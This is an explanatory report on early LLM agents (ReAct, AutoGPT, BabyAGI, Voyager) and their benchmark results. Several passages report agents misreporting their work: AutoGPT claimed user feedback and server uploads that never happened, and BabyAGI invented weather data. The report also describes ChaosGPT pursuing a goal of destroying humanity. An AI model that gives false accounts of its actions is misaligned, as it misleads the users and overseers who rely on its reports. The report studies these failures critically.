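# Agents built on chat models without agentic training, from AutoGPT onward

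## What is an agent built on a chat model, and what counts as agentic training?

An agent built on a chat model is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, in which a language model chooses each step and ordinary software carries it out. Programmers began building such agents in large numbers in 2023, when they connected models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 to software for searching the web, editing files and running code. AutoGPT was the best known of these agents. OpenAI sold GPT-4 as a model for conversation, and as far as outsiders knew, nobody had trained it on long chains of action. These agents are therefore close to a natural experiment in how much autonomy a model can show when trained only to write and answer.

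### Base models and chat models

A language model takes text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, largely from the web.

Continuing a document is different from doing what a user asks. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives an example. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the base model GPT-3 produced more requests, such as to explain gravity to a six-year-old, explain the big bang, and explain evolution. This is a sensible continuation, since many web pages are lists of exercises. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further training, began its answer with "People went to the moon".

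That further training turns a base model into a chat model, which follows instructions and holds a conversation. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate those answers on a set of about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked rival outputs, and a second model was trained on rankings for 33,000 prompts to predict which output people would prefer. Reinforcement learning then pushed the first model towards outputs that the second one scored highly. The contractors preferred a version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many.

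The contractors labelled 45.6% of those prompts as requests to generate text, 12.4% as open questions, 11.2% as brainstorming and 8.4% as chat. Rewriting, summarizing and similar tasks made up most of the rest. None of the named categories required a model to do something, look at the outcome and then do something else.

### The loop

Both kinds of model only write text. If a model writes "delete the old report", the file remains until another program reads that sentence and deletes the file. When Microsoft began offering models that could write requests for tools, it told customers that the models generate the calls, but "it's up to you to execute them".

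The program that executes them is the scaffold: ordinary software that prompts the model repeatedly, carries out the actions it chooses and returns the results. Model and scaffold together, pursuing a goal over many steps, make an agent. The basic loop runs like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model a text containing the goal, the permitted actions and often a worked example or two.
2. The model writes a thought and then an action in the agreed format.
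3. The scaffold halts the model at that point and executes the action. (Without the halt, a text predictor would simply go on to write an invented result.)
4. The scaffold adds the real result to the end of the text and sends the whole thing back.
5. The cycle repeats until the model writes a "finish" action or the scaffold reaches its limit on steps.

Here is an invented run, with the goal "Add up the March invoices and save the total in total.txt".

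| Step | Thought (model) | Action (model) | Result (scaffold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The invoices are probably in march.txt. | read march.txt | Error: no such file |
| 2 | I should check what files exist. | list files | march.csv, notes.txt |
| 3 | It is a .csv file. | read march.csv | 120, 75, 310 |
| 4 | 120 + 75 + 310 = 505. | write 505 to total.txt | Saved |
| 5 | The total is in place. | finish | Run ends |

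An ordered record of thoughts, actions and results like this one is called a trajectory. In this simple design, it is also the agent's entire memory. The model's weights do not change during the run, and the agent can recover in step 2 only because the error message is now part of the text that the model continues.

### ReAct

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), whose name joins "reasoning" and "acting", gave the loop the form that most later scaffolds copied. At step $t$, an agent has a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ of observations and past actions, and picks its next action from a set $A$. ReAct enlarges that set to $\hat{A} = A \cup L$, where $L$ is all of language. An action drawn from $L$, called a thought, changes nothing in the outside world and returns no observation. Its only effect is to lengthen the context, which later steps can use. Thoughts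 can split a goal into parts, keep track of what has been done, or supply common sense about where to look next.

The main experiments used PaLM-540B, a Google base model, without further training. Its prompt contained one to six worked examples, which people had made by solving a task and typing their thoughts above their actions. Two of the tests already had agents trained specifically for them, so the prompted model could be compared directly with trained ones.

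*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turned household chores into a text game. The player must find an object and put it somewhere, often after cleaning, heating or cooling it, by typing commands such as "go to coffeetable 1" and reading the results. A single task can involve more than 50 locations and take an expert more than 50 steps, so the player has to search systematically and keep track of subgoals. It also helps to have common knowledge, such as that a desk lamp is more likely to be on a desk than in a fridge. The 134 test tasks take place in rooms absent from the training set. BUTLER, the trained agent used for comparison, was a much smaller network that had learned to imitate about 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of task.

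WebShop is a simulated online store, which Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, filled with 1.18 million real Amazon products and 12,087 written instructions. One instruction asks for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, with puffy soles, for under 90 dollars. The agent types searches, clicks through results, chooses options and buys one item. Its reward is

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + \text{price within limit}}{\text{attributes asked} + \text{options asked} + 1}$$

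where the first factor penalizes buying the wrong kind of product altogether. The sneaker instruction has two hidden attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price, so the right shoe with a hard sole earns 3/4. Only a full 1 counts as a success.

| Agent | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct prompting | 71% best of six prompts, 57% average | 40.0% |
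| Same examples with the thoughts removed | 45% best of six | 30.1% |
| Imitation learning | 37% (BUTLER, best of eight) | 29.1% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | not tested | 28.7% |
| Human experts | not tested | 59.6% |

Even the worst of the six ReAct prompts reached 48% on ALFWorld. The results show that a base model can run the loop, and that written thoughts account for a good part of its success. We can't conclude from them that training for action is worth little, because the comparison is between a very large text predictor and small specialists, and the ALFWorld specialist, BUTLER, was not the strongest available. Yao and colleagues mention in a footnote that other researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 3,553 tasks and got much better results than BUTLER's. They left that model out of the comparison because it was trained on all the task types together.

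Yao and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in the same paper, using HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two or more Wikipedia passages. They tested smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 and 62 billion parameters. Both did worse with ReAct prompting than with any of the other three prompting methods. After the researchers fine-tuned the models to imitate just 3,000 successful trajectories, ReAct became the best of the four methods. Each fine-tuned model also beat a prompted model roughly eight times its size. The 8-billion model beat the 62-billion one, and the 62-billion model beat the 540-billion one, whichever prompting method the larger model used.

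The loop did not always help the large model either. Prompted PaLM-540B got 27.4% on HotpotQA with ReAct and 29.4% when it reasoned from memory without searching. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the sampled failures without search and none with it. But faulty reasoning, which included runs where the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions, rose from 16% of failures to 47%.

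PaLM-540B had no instruction training. Yao and colleagues reran ALFWorld with a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and success rose to 78.4%. They suggested the instruction training as a possible reason. On WebShop, however, the same GPT-3 scored 35.8% against PaLM's 40%, according to *ReAct Prompting*, the page that hosts their code. Two models from two companies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of instruction training. The more obvious gain was convenience, because programmers can describe the format to a chat model instead of demonstrating it. The code page pointed readers to a ready-made "zero-shot" ReAct agent, which needs no worked examples, in the programming library LangChain. The WebShop prompt in *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) still uses the ReAct pattern, requiring a line marked "Thought" and then one marked "Action".

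### Why a text predictor can do this at all

The web is full of text about getting things done, such as recipes, repair manuals, project plans, forum threads in which someone fixes a computer step by step, and terminal logs in which each command precedes its output. To predict such text well, a model has to learn a lot about which actions fit which situations and what tends to follow. If the prompt gives two complete examples of thought, action and result, then starts a third with a new task, the model will most likely continue with a thought about that task in the same format. In *DICE* (2025), choosing better examples for the prompt raised ReAct's success rate from 57.5% to 67.9% on ALFWorld and from 28% to 35% on WebShop.

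*Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that this ability is shallow. Natural text rarely contains a whole trajectory, from question through every intermediate step to answer, so a prompt full of trajectories is unlike most of what the model learned from. On this view, the model has learned which steps look plausible in context but not why they work, so it should do well on tasks similar to its examples and fail on less similar ones. The paper argues for this claim but doesn't test it experimentally. ReAct's scores don't refute it, because the ALFWorld prompts used examples of the same task type as the test task, and prompting should succeed there even if the claim is right.

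### The training ladder

Kinds of training fall on a scale, and whether an agent's behaviour came "without agentic training" depends on where on that scale agentic training is taken to begin. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly orders styles of agent, from a plain query to fine-tuning by reinforcement learning.

1. **Text prediction.** This produces a base model.
2. **Instruction training.** Demonstrations and human preferences turn the base model into a chat model.
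3. **Function-calling training.** The model learns to request a tool in a fixed format. OpenAI introduced this in June 2023 with new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. According to OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), fine-tuning had taught them to detect when a function was needed and to answer in JSON, a standard data format. A question about the weather in Boston, for instance, becomes a call to a weather function with "Boston" filled in.
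4. **Imitation of trajectories.** The model learns to reproduce recorded runs, as BUTLER did, and as the smaller PaLM models did with their 3,000 examples.
5. **Reinforcement learning in environments.** The model attempts tasks itself, and training strengthens whatever led to success.

In the rest of this report, agentic training means imitation of trajectories and reinforcement learning in environments. Function-calling training is a borderline case. The programmer Willison (2023) described function calling on the day of its release as "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern", with models fine-tuned to execute it, and on that view the training counts as agentic. But a model can learn to write one function call correctly without learning anything about pursuing a goal over twenty of them, and OpenAI did not disclose in its announcement whether the training examples covered several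 steps.

The mere presence of reinforcement learning does not settle the matter, since chat models get some too. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, make the difference exact. In preference training an episode consists of one prompt and one response $a$, and the model maximizes the expected reward $\mathbb{E}[r(a)]$. In agentic reinforcement learning the model acts, the environment changes, the model sees part of the new state and acts again, and the quantity to maximize is a sum over the whole trajectory:

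$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $R$ is the reward, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An early step that receives no reward can still be reinforced because it made a later success possible. Preference training cannot teach this because its episodes have no later steps.

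Reasoning training, which rewards correct answers after long written reasoning, does not fit well on the ladder. Without tools, it counts as single-response training under Zhang and colleagues' definition, but Sang and colleagues treat OpenAI's reasoning model o1 as the first model with planning trained into its weights. It is best to keep reasoning training as a separate category, since a model might well plan better after it without ever having acted in an environment.

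Developers now often combine different kinds of agentic training. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) describes a recipe that starts with supervised learning on synthetic trajectories and continues with reinforcement learning that also rewards intermediate actions. ALFWorld and WebShop are now also used for training. The reinforcement-learning experiments in *R$^3$L* (2026) use 3,553 training tasks from ALFWorld and 4,096 from WebShop. A high score on either test today may therefore reflect training on that test's own kind of task, which PaLM-540B did not have when it was given only a handful of examples.

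## How did AutoGPT and BabyAGI work, and what did they accomplish?

About two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, two people independently published programs that ran OpenAI's models in a loop on whatever goal a user typed in. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, posted the first version of BabyAGI on Twitter on 28 March. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of the Edinburgh company Significant Gravitas, uploaded AutoGPT to the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March.

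Richards and Nakajima both started with more specific goals than building a general-purpose agent. Richards wanted a program that would email him the day's AI news, according to a Fast Company article excerpted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI*, but he found that existing models struggled with tasks that needed long-term planning. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, traced Nakajima's program to a fashion for using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder". Nakajima tried to automate the whole company, and only later decided that his prototype would work better as an agent for tasks. A friend came up with the name BabyAGI, in which AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Nakajima (2023), in *babyagi*, noted that he did not mean to imply he had built AGI.

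Both programs spread quickly. According to Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*, AutoGPT passed 100,000 GitHub stars on 21 April, more than the programming language Go had, while BabyAGI had 12,000. A star is a bookmark that takes one click, so these counts reflect curiosity more than use. Nakajima, who was new to GitHub, asked contributors for patience because he reviewed their code at night after putting his children to bed.

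### AutoGPT's cycle

An AutoGPT user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. The scaffold copied these into a system message, the standing instructions at the top of the model's context, which Weng (2023) reproduced. The rest of the message was the same for every user and included a list of 20 commands. These let the model search Google, open a web page and ask a question about it, and read, write, extend, search or delete files. The model could also copy a code repository, analyse or improve code, write tests, run a Python program, generate an image and send a tweet. Four commands managed helper agents that ran on GPT-3.5, OpenAI's cheaper and weaker model. The other two were "do nothing" and "task complete"; the second shut the program down.

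Each cycle followed the basic agent loop, but the scaffold also put any stored notes that looked relevant into the prompt and waited for the user's approval before running a command. The model had to reply with one block of JSON containing its thoughts and a single command.

*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) includes several of these replies from GPT-4. In one, the goal was to buy a pink two-pack of hair towels for less than $20 in WebShop, a simulated store that ReAct's developers had also used.

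| Field | What the model had to write | GPT-4's entry, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Its current thought | There is a matching item below $20 |
| Reasoning | Why it thinks so | The first result fits and costs $4.99 |
| Plan | A short list of next steps | Click the item, check the details, buy it |
| Criticism | Constructive self-criticism | Going back to the search page is unnecessary |
| Command | One action with its arguments | Click on the first product |

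This format follows ReAct's pattern of a thought followed by an action, but splits the thought under required headings. The command comes last, so the reasoning, plan and criticism can all affect which command the model chooses. The system message also contained general advice, for example that every command has a cost and that the agent should finish in as few steps as possible.

OpenAI did not announce models fine-tuned for function calls until June, so AutoGPT at first had to request JSON in its prompt, and the models did not always return valid JSON. Weng observed that a lot of AutoGPT's code was for parsing this output, and called the program a "cool proof-of-concept demo" with quite a lot of reliability issues.

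AutoGPT's system message gave a short-term memory limit of about 4,000 words and instructed the model to save important information to files immediately. The scaffold could also keep notes in a store that it searched by meaning. In the standard method, which Weng explains, software converts each stored text into a vector $x_i$, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It also converts the current query into a vector $q$ and retrieves the $k$ texts with the largest inner products $q \cdot x_i$. An agent can therefore draw on far more text than fits in the model's context, provided that the search returns the right pieces. Users could also load documents into AutoGPT's store before a run. The scaffold split them into overlapping chunks, by default up to 4,000 units long with an overlap of 200.

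The project's README, *Auto-GPT*, introduced the program as an attempt to make GPT-4 fully autonomous, but by default a person had to authorize each command. The user could type "y" to approve one step, "y -N" to approve the next N, "n" to quit, or a comment for the model to consider. A "continuous mode" removed the approvals, but the developers advised against it because the agent might run forever or do things its user would not have authorized.

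### BabyAGI's task list

BabyAGI was much smaller. Nakajima's script had 140 lines, of which 105 were code, and used GPT-3.5 unless the user chose another model. Where AutoGPT decided on one command at a time, BabyAGI kept a written list of tasks and worked on the one at the top. It called the model for three different jobs, which LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* reproduces in code:

1. An execution prompt gave the model the objective, the current task and a list of completed tasks, and asked for a response.
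2. The scaffold saved the response in a vector store.
3. A task-creation prompt gave the model that response and the unfinished tasks, and asked for new tasks that did not overlap with them.
4. A prioritization prompt asked the model to put the whole list in order without removing anything.
5. The scaffold took the new first task and began again.

In LangChain's version of BabyAGI, the execution prompt included the names of up to five earlier tasks, but not their results. The program stored each result and included it in only one later prompt, the task-creation prompt that came immediately afterwards. None of the prompts included an instruction to check whether the objective had been met, and the loop ran indefinitely unless the programmer set a maximum number of cycles.

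The guide's demonstration shows the effect of this design. The objective was to write a weather report for San Francisco, with a limit of three cycles. In the first cycle, the model wrote a to-do list. In the second, it reported that it had gathered data and that temperatures would range from 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. In the third, it put the range at 60 to 70 degrees and added that the sky was clear. The model had no access to weather data, so it invented all of these figures, and the execution prompt for the third cycle did not include the earlier figures. The task list grew from one item to five and then to nine, with "publish the weather report" still at the bottom when the run ended.

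LangChain described BabyAGI as an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks". Kahn reported that Nakajima's original did not act on its answers, though other developers soon connected versions of it to the internet. Running BabyAGI without tools can therefore test whether a chat model writes sensible subtasks, but not how it copes with the results of real actions.

### What users and journalists found

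Kahn listed impressive early demonstrations by people who had posted videos of BabyAGI searching for sales prospects, used AutoGPT to research products and prepare podcasts, or had versions of it write, test and debug software. These examples show that a run could succeed, but not how often, because people rarely post videos of failed attempts. The README for Richards's AutoGPT warned that it might not perform well in complex business settings and added, "if it actually does, please share your results!"

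Avram Piltch spent a couple of weeks with both programs that April. In Tom's Hardware's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI Are AI’s New Hotness, But They Suck Right Now*, he reported that he could not find one practical use that they handled well. In his best session, he asked AutoGPT for a three-page website for an imaginary web-design company. After about 45 minutes and dozens of steps, he had the three HTML files, but the home page described a team of experienced developers that did not exist. He had specified a privacy policy saying that the company collected no user data, but the model wrote one listing the kinds of data it might collect.

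AutoGPT also generated reports of actions it could not take. While writing a Windows tutorial, it wrote that it would test the draft on a group of users. Piltch approved the step to see what would happen. About ten seconds later, AutoGPT wrote that it had refined the tutorial "based on the feedback received", though the text had barely changed. In the website session, it wrote about uploading the files to a server, though it had no command or password for doing so, and later wrote about its successes with the transfer.

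BabyAGI had trouble getting past its first task. When Piltch asked for five Windows tutorials, it made a list and wrote the first one, then replaced the list and started again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had already covered. It kept doing this until he stopped it manually. AutoGPT users also complained of endless loops, which many developers attributed to the agent's poor memory of what it had already done. Will Knight of *Wired* gave AutoGPT a simpler task, finding a public figure's email address, but it failed to find the correct one.

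Piltch's main complaint was that the agents never asked for the details a human web designer would have wanted. He exaggerated when he wrote that the user had no chance to intervene, since AutoGPT accepted comments at every step. But its system message instructed the model to make decisions "without seeking user assistance", so its failure to ask questions doesn't show that chat models couldn't ask them. GPT-Engineer, another program of the time, instructed the model to ask the user for clarification. In the conversation Weng reproduced, the user requests a Super Mario game, and the model lists what is unclear and asks about the levels and characters before any coding begins.

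A stuck agent could also be expensive, because each step sends the accumulated text through the model again. At the lowest GPT-4 prices that spring, a thousand tokens cost 3 cents to read and 6 cents to write. A step that read 4,000 tokens and wrote 500 would cost 15 cents, and fifty such steps would cost $7.50, even if the agent made no progress. AutoGPT's developers said a full day of development could cost up to $20 in fees. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist whom Kahn interviewed, considered accidental bills the most immediate risk of these programs.

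One user created an agent called ChaosGPT by instructing AutoGPT to destroy humanity, dominate the world and become immortal. It reportedly looked up nuclear weapons and posted hostile tweets about people. Searching and tweeting were among AutoGPT's standard commands, but none of those commands came close to what the goal required. The episode shows that the model would accept such a goal and take first steps towards it. It is weak evidence about how dangerous the system was, because ChaosGPT got no further than many agents with harmless goals.

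### The WebShop and ALFWorld tests

In June 2023, Yang and colleagues reported benchmark results for AutoGPT on the first 50 shopping instructions in WebShop and the 134 unseen household games in ALFWorld. They gave AutoGPT each instruction as its goal and each action allowed in the shop or game as a tool. They compared it with smaller models that had learned each task by imitation.

| Agent | WebShop success | WebShop runs ending in a purchase | ALFWorld success |
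|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 24.0% | 68% | 48.5% |
| AutoGPT with Claude | 14.0% | 96% | 8.2% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-3.5 | 12.0% | 86% | 7.5% |
| AutoGPT with Vicuna | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Model trained by imitation | 22.7% | 100% | 30.6% |
| Rule: buy the first search result | 6.0% | 100% | not tested |

The WebShop result is close to a tie. GPT-4 bought the right product 12 times out of 50, against an average of slightly more than 11 for the imitation model. The standard error of a success rate $p$ over $n$ attempts is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, here about 6 percentage points, so GPT-4's true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 36%. On ALFWorld the standard error is about 4 points and the plausible range is 40% to 57%, well above the imitation model's 30.6%. GPT-4 was also allowed fewer steps, with 35 in ALFWorld and 20 in WebShop, compared with 50 and 100 for the imitation models.

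In the shop, the imitation model always bought something, so it got partial credit for near misses. This gave it a higher average reward than GPT-4 (57.7 against 46.1 out of 100). GPT-4 ended 16 of its 50 runs without a purchase, but when it did buy, it bought the right item 35% of the time. Yang and colleagues argue that a real customer might prefer no purchase to a wrong one. That is reasonable, although some of those 16 runs may have ended without a purchase because GPT-4 reached the 20-step limit.

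Success depended heavily on the model. With the same scaffold and tools, GPT-4 won 65 ALFWorld games, Claude 11 and GPT-3.5 10. The weaker models were also bad at recognizing whether they had finished. Yang and colleagues recorded 87% of GPT-3.5's games as completed, but fewer than 8% as successful. Claude and GPT-3.5 particularly struggled with unstated steps, such as how to heat a mug when told to heat it and put it on the countertop. Vicuna, an open model trained for conversation, scored zero because it could not produce replies in the required format, at least in the WebShop test.

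AutoGPT performed poorly when Yang and colleagues gave it only written instructions for the tools, and improved significantly once they added one to three examples of each. The examples showed single tools rather than whole games, and the researchers suspected that complete games would have helped Claude and GPT-3.5. The ReAct results support that suspicion. PaLM-540B, an older base model, averaged 57% on the same 134 games when its prompt showed complete games of the relevant type. GPT-4 inside AutoGPT did worse. The set-ups differ too much to rank the two scaffolds, but a couple of complete example games may have helped more than the plan and self-criticism that AutoGPT required.

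Yang and colleagues also tried giving AutoGPT hints from the imitation model at each step. With the five most likely actions as hints, GPT-4's WebShop score rose from 24% to 32%. With one hint per step in ALFWorld, GPT-4 improved slightly, to 51.5%, but GPT-3.5 fell from 7.5% to 3.0%. In one game, GPT-3.5 had just visited shelf 2 when the hint was to go there again. It agreed, and wrote under "criticism" that it had not searched the shelf thoroughly enough the first time. Here the self-criticism only justified repeating a useless action. Without hints, GPT-3.5 had moved on to shelf 3 in the same game. The imitation model also got stuck, despite its training on expert play, and in one game it went to shelf 5 dozens of times in a row.

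### Why the scores look better than the reviews

ALFWorld removes many opportunities to go wrong, which partly explains how an agent could win almost half its games there when another couldn't follow a simple instruction about a privacy policy. In one published game about cleaning a bar of soap, the scaffold listed 17 available actions, and GPT-4 had to pick one. If an action has no effect, the game returns "Nothing happens". The program can also check with certainty whether the clean soap is on the countertop. Piltch's website had no such checks. When AutoGPT wrote that it had consulted users, no part of the system checked this against the commands it had run, and the false statement became part of the context for the next step.

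The tested version of AutoGPT was also better prepared than the one people downloaded. Yang and colleagues had written tools for the two tasks and added examples. They saw poor performance without examples, and the standard system message that Weng reproduced has none, only a menu of general commands. Many users also had a weaker model. AutoGPT had a mode for people without access to GPT-4, and BabyAGI ran on GPT-3.5 by default. In the tests, AutoGPT won 10 of 134 games with GPT-3.5.

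Longer goals were harder still. An ALFWorld game is one short task, but a goal like "build a website" contains several, and all of them have to succeed. If a goal required five independent subtasks, each as hard as one ALFWorld game, an agent with a 48.5% success rate would complete all five only about 2.7% of the time ($0.485^5$). This is only an illustration, since real subtasks vary in difficulty and a user can repair some mistakes, but it shows how an agent can complete nearly half of its short tasks and still fail at almost every long project. The benchmark therefore does not justify Yang and colleagues' conclusion that AutoGPT had proved its potential for practical use. They themselves cautioned that two tasks could not represent the range of real situations.

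GPT-4 could probably pursue a short, well-defined goal through a few dozen steps, with no known training for that kind of work. Other researchers used AutoGPT as a point of comparison in Minecraft, which adds evidence from a more open environment.

### What became of the two projects

In October 2023 Significant Gravitas raised $12 million to develop AutoGPT further. The project added a benchmark for agents, a template for building new ones and a graphical interface. The original agent never reached full autonomy. AutoGPT's *Introduction* still has the user approve every action, and says in a footnote to the aim of carrying out any task that "it isn't quite there yet". The developers have since renamed the original program AutoGPT Classic and stopped supporting it. *AutoGPT Classic* describes the program as an experiment that has concluded its initial research phase, and warns that its code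 has known security vulnerabilities.

The name AutoGPT now refers mainly to the AutoGPT Platform, where users build and run agents that automate workflows. The repository had 166,200 stars by September 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. In May 2026 it was still receiving updates and had 184,000 stars, according to the listing *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT*. Well over half of those stars therefore date from the first month, when the program had the fewest capabilities.

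Nakajima archived the original BabyAGI in September 2024 and reused the name for other experiments. BabyAGI 2 stores functions in a database and lets an agent load them, run them and write new ones. BabyAGI 3 is a small assistant for research, email and scheduling, according to the AI Agent Knowledge Base. VIPS's *BabyAGI (Original 2023)* concludes that the original script "didn't solve real problems well" but taught thousands of developers how to build an agent from a task list and a loop, and credits it with influencing later agent frameworks such as CrewAI and LangGraph.

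## What did GPT-4 achieve in Minecraft, chemistry and a simulated town?

In 2023 several research groups built agents for specific settings, rather than for any goal a user might type in. Voyager played Minecraft. Coscientist and ChemCrow planned chemical experiments and had laboratory robots carry them out. Generative Agents filled a simulated town with 25 characters. The first three used GPT-4, while the town ran on the weaker GPT-3.5 because OpenAI still offered programmers access to GPT-4 by invitation only. All four were more impressive than most of what people got from AutoGPT, but their developers had also built far more around the model, so it is unclear which part explains the better results.

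### Voyager's design

Minecraft has no fixed goal. Players explore a world made of blocks, gather materials and craft them into tools, which let them gather the materials for better tools. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone one can mine iron, and an iron one can mine diamonds.

*VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 play Minecraft by writing programs. In each round, GPT-4 wrote a JavaScript function and the scaffold ran it in the game. One function could contain many actions, so the model did not have to choose every move separately.

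GPT-4 chose what to try next using a prompt called the "automatic curriculum". The prompt gave it the overall aim of discovering as many diverse things as possible, a description of the character's situation, and lists of the tasks it had completed and failed. GPT-4 had to reason about its progress and then name a single task that was new but not too hard. GPT-3.5 supplied background by asking and answering questions about the game. The prompt left out some information at first, such as health, hunger and the time of day, which were added only after the agent had completed 15 tasks.

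The scaffold saved programs that worked in a skill library. GPT-3.5 wrote a short description of each one, and the scaffold searched these descriptions by meaning, much as AutoGPT searched its notes. Whenever GPT-4 wrote new code, the scaffold gave it the five closest matches. In a test of 309 searches, the right skill was among those five 96.5% of the time.

The third part was a loop that gave GPT-4 up to four attempts at each task, with feedback after every attempt. A stone shovel, which Wang and colleagues use as an example, shows how the parts fit together:

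1. The curriculum proposes a task in a fixed form, such as "Craft 1 stone shovel".
2. The scaffold sends GPT-4 the task, some general advice from GPT-3.5, the five closest skills and a list of available commands. GPT-4 writes a plan and a function.
3. The scaffold runs the function. The game log reports that the character needs two more sticks to make the shovel, and two more planks to make the sticks.
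4. GPT-4 receives this log along with its old code. It rewrites the function to check for sticks, then for planks, and to collect an acacia log if there is not enough wood.
5. A second GPT-4 prompt acts as a checker. It compares the task with the character's inventory and returns a verdict, with advice if the attempt failed.
6. Once the checker approves, the scaffold stores the function as craftStoneShovel and asks the curriculum for another task. After four failed attempts it lists the task as failed, and the curriculum can propose it again later.

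Error messages from the program itself also helped GPT-4 correct its mistakes. GPT-4 once tried to make an "acacia axe", received an error message that Minecraft has no such item, and rewrote the code to make a wooden axe.

Success was fairly easy to check because most tasks left evidence in the inventory. The checker's instructions included worked examples, such as that a piece of rotten flesh means the character has killed a zombie. Wang and colleagues also set up the curriculum to avoid building, placing, planting and trading, since text alone often could not confirm success. The checker still made mistakes, for instance by failing to recognize string as evidence that the character had killed a spider.

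### How far Voyager got

Over three runs of 160 rounds each, Voyager found an average of 63 different items per run, 3.3 times as many as AutoGPT, the best competing agent. According to the paper's item lists, AutoGPT found 11, 22 and 25 items in its three runs. The other two competitors, ReAct and Reflexion (a variant of ReAct that adds written self-criticism), never found more than five.

The table shows the average number of rounds each agent needed to make its first tool of each kind, with the number of successful runs in brackets.

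| Agent | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 (3 of 3) | 11 (3 of 3) | 21 (3 of 3) | 102 (1 of 3) |
| Voyager without skill library | 7 (3 of 3) | 9 (3 of 3) | 29 (3 of 3) | none |
| AutoGPT | 92 (3 of 3) | 94 (3 of 3) | 135 (3 of 3) | none |
| ReAct | none | none | none | none |
| Reflexion | none | none | none | none |

AutoGPT's perfect record on iron tools is doubtful because the list for its first run contains no tools. Either the table describes different runs, or the table or the list is wrong.

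ReAct and Reflexion did badly partly because they were told to explore the world and get as many items as possible, and neither had a component for dividing this goal into smaller tasks, whereas AutoGPT had GPT-4 break it into subgoals. The result is therefore weak evidence against ReAct's basic cycle. Voyager used a similar cycle within each task, after its curriculum had chosen a manageable one.

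In a second test, Wang and colleagues put the agents in a new world with an empty inventory and asked for a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava or a compass. Each agent had three attempts per item and 50 rounds per attempt. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts and AutoGPT in none, although GPT-4 divided the goal into subgoals for both. Voyager had made a diamond tool in only one of the earlier runs, and its three diamond pickaxes in this test suggest that this was partly because nobody had asked it for one.

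The checker explains this gap better than the skill library does. The version of AutoGPT that Wang and colleagues wrote for Minecraft treated a subgoal as complete whenever the code ran without an error, so it could move on to smelting iron without having found any. AutoGPT had the same weakness outside the game, where it reported the results of user tests that never took place. The skill library mainly made Voyager faster, cutting the average for a diamond pickaxe from 36 rounds to 19. Voyager still succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without the library, while AutoGPT succeeded in only 4 of 12 when it had access to it.

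Wang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of Voyager one at a time:

- When they drew tasks at random from a list of 101 items, the number of items found fell by 93%. Many tasks came up before the character had the tools for them.
- Removing the checker cost 73% of the items.
- GPT-4 found 5.7 times as many items as GPT-3.5 did when GPT-3.5 wrote the code. GPT-4 still chose and checked the tasks in both cases, so the whole difference came from the quality of the programs.

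A task list written by hand also did worse than the automatic curriculum, but that comparison is unfair because the list contained ten steps towards a diamond, while the score was the number of different items.

Voyager performed about as well with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had fine-tuned for function calling, as with the March version. Voyager prompted GPT-4 for ordinary code and didn't use the function-calling format, so the comparison doesn't measure how useful that format is. It does suggest that the fine-tuning had no large side effect on the model's ability to pursue a long series of tasks.

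### What the interface did for Voyager

Voyager acted through Mineflayer, a library of commands for controlling a Minecraft character, instead of pressing keys. Wang and colleagues used the library to write further commands. A single command could find and mine a block up to 32 blocks away, or attack a creature and collect what it dropped. The scaffold gave GPT-4 a text description of the surroundings instead of an image of the screen, because the version then available to programmers could not process images. If the character died, it revived nearby with all its possessions.

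This made the game much easier than it is for a person. *Collaborating Action by Action* (2025), which introduced another Mineflayer-based system, notes that the library does not reflect how an average human plays. Agents that played more like humans, through mouse and keyboard, had needed extensive game-specific training. Voyager's developers did not claim to have solved that problem. Voyager also could not see what it was building, so it needed human help to build a house and a portal. People looked at the structures and told GPT-4 what to fix, or broke the job into smaller steps.

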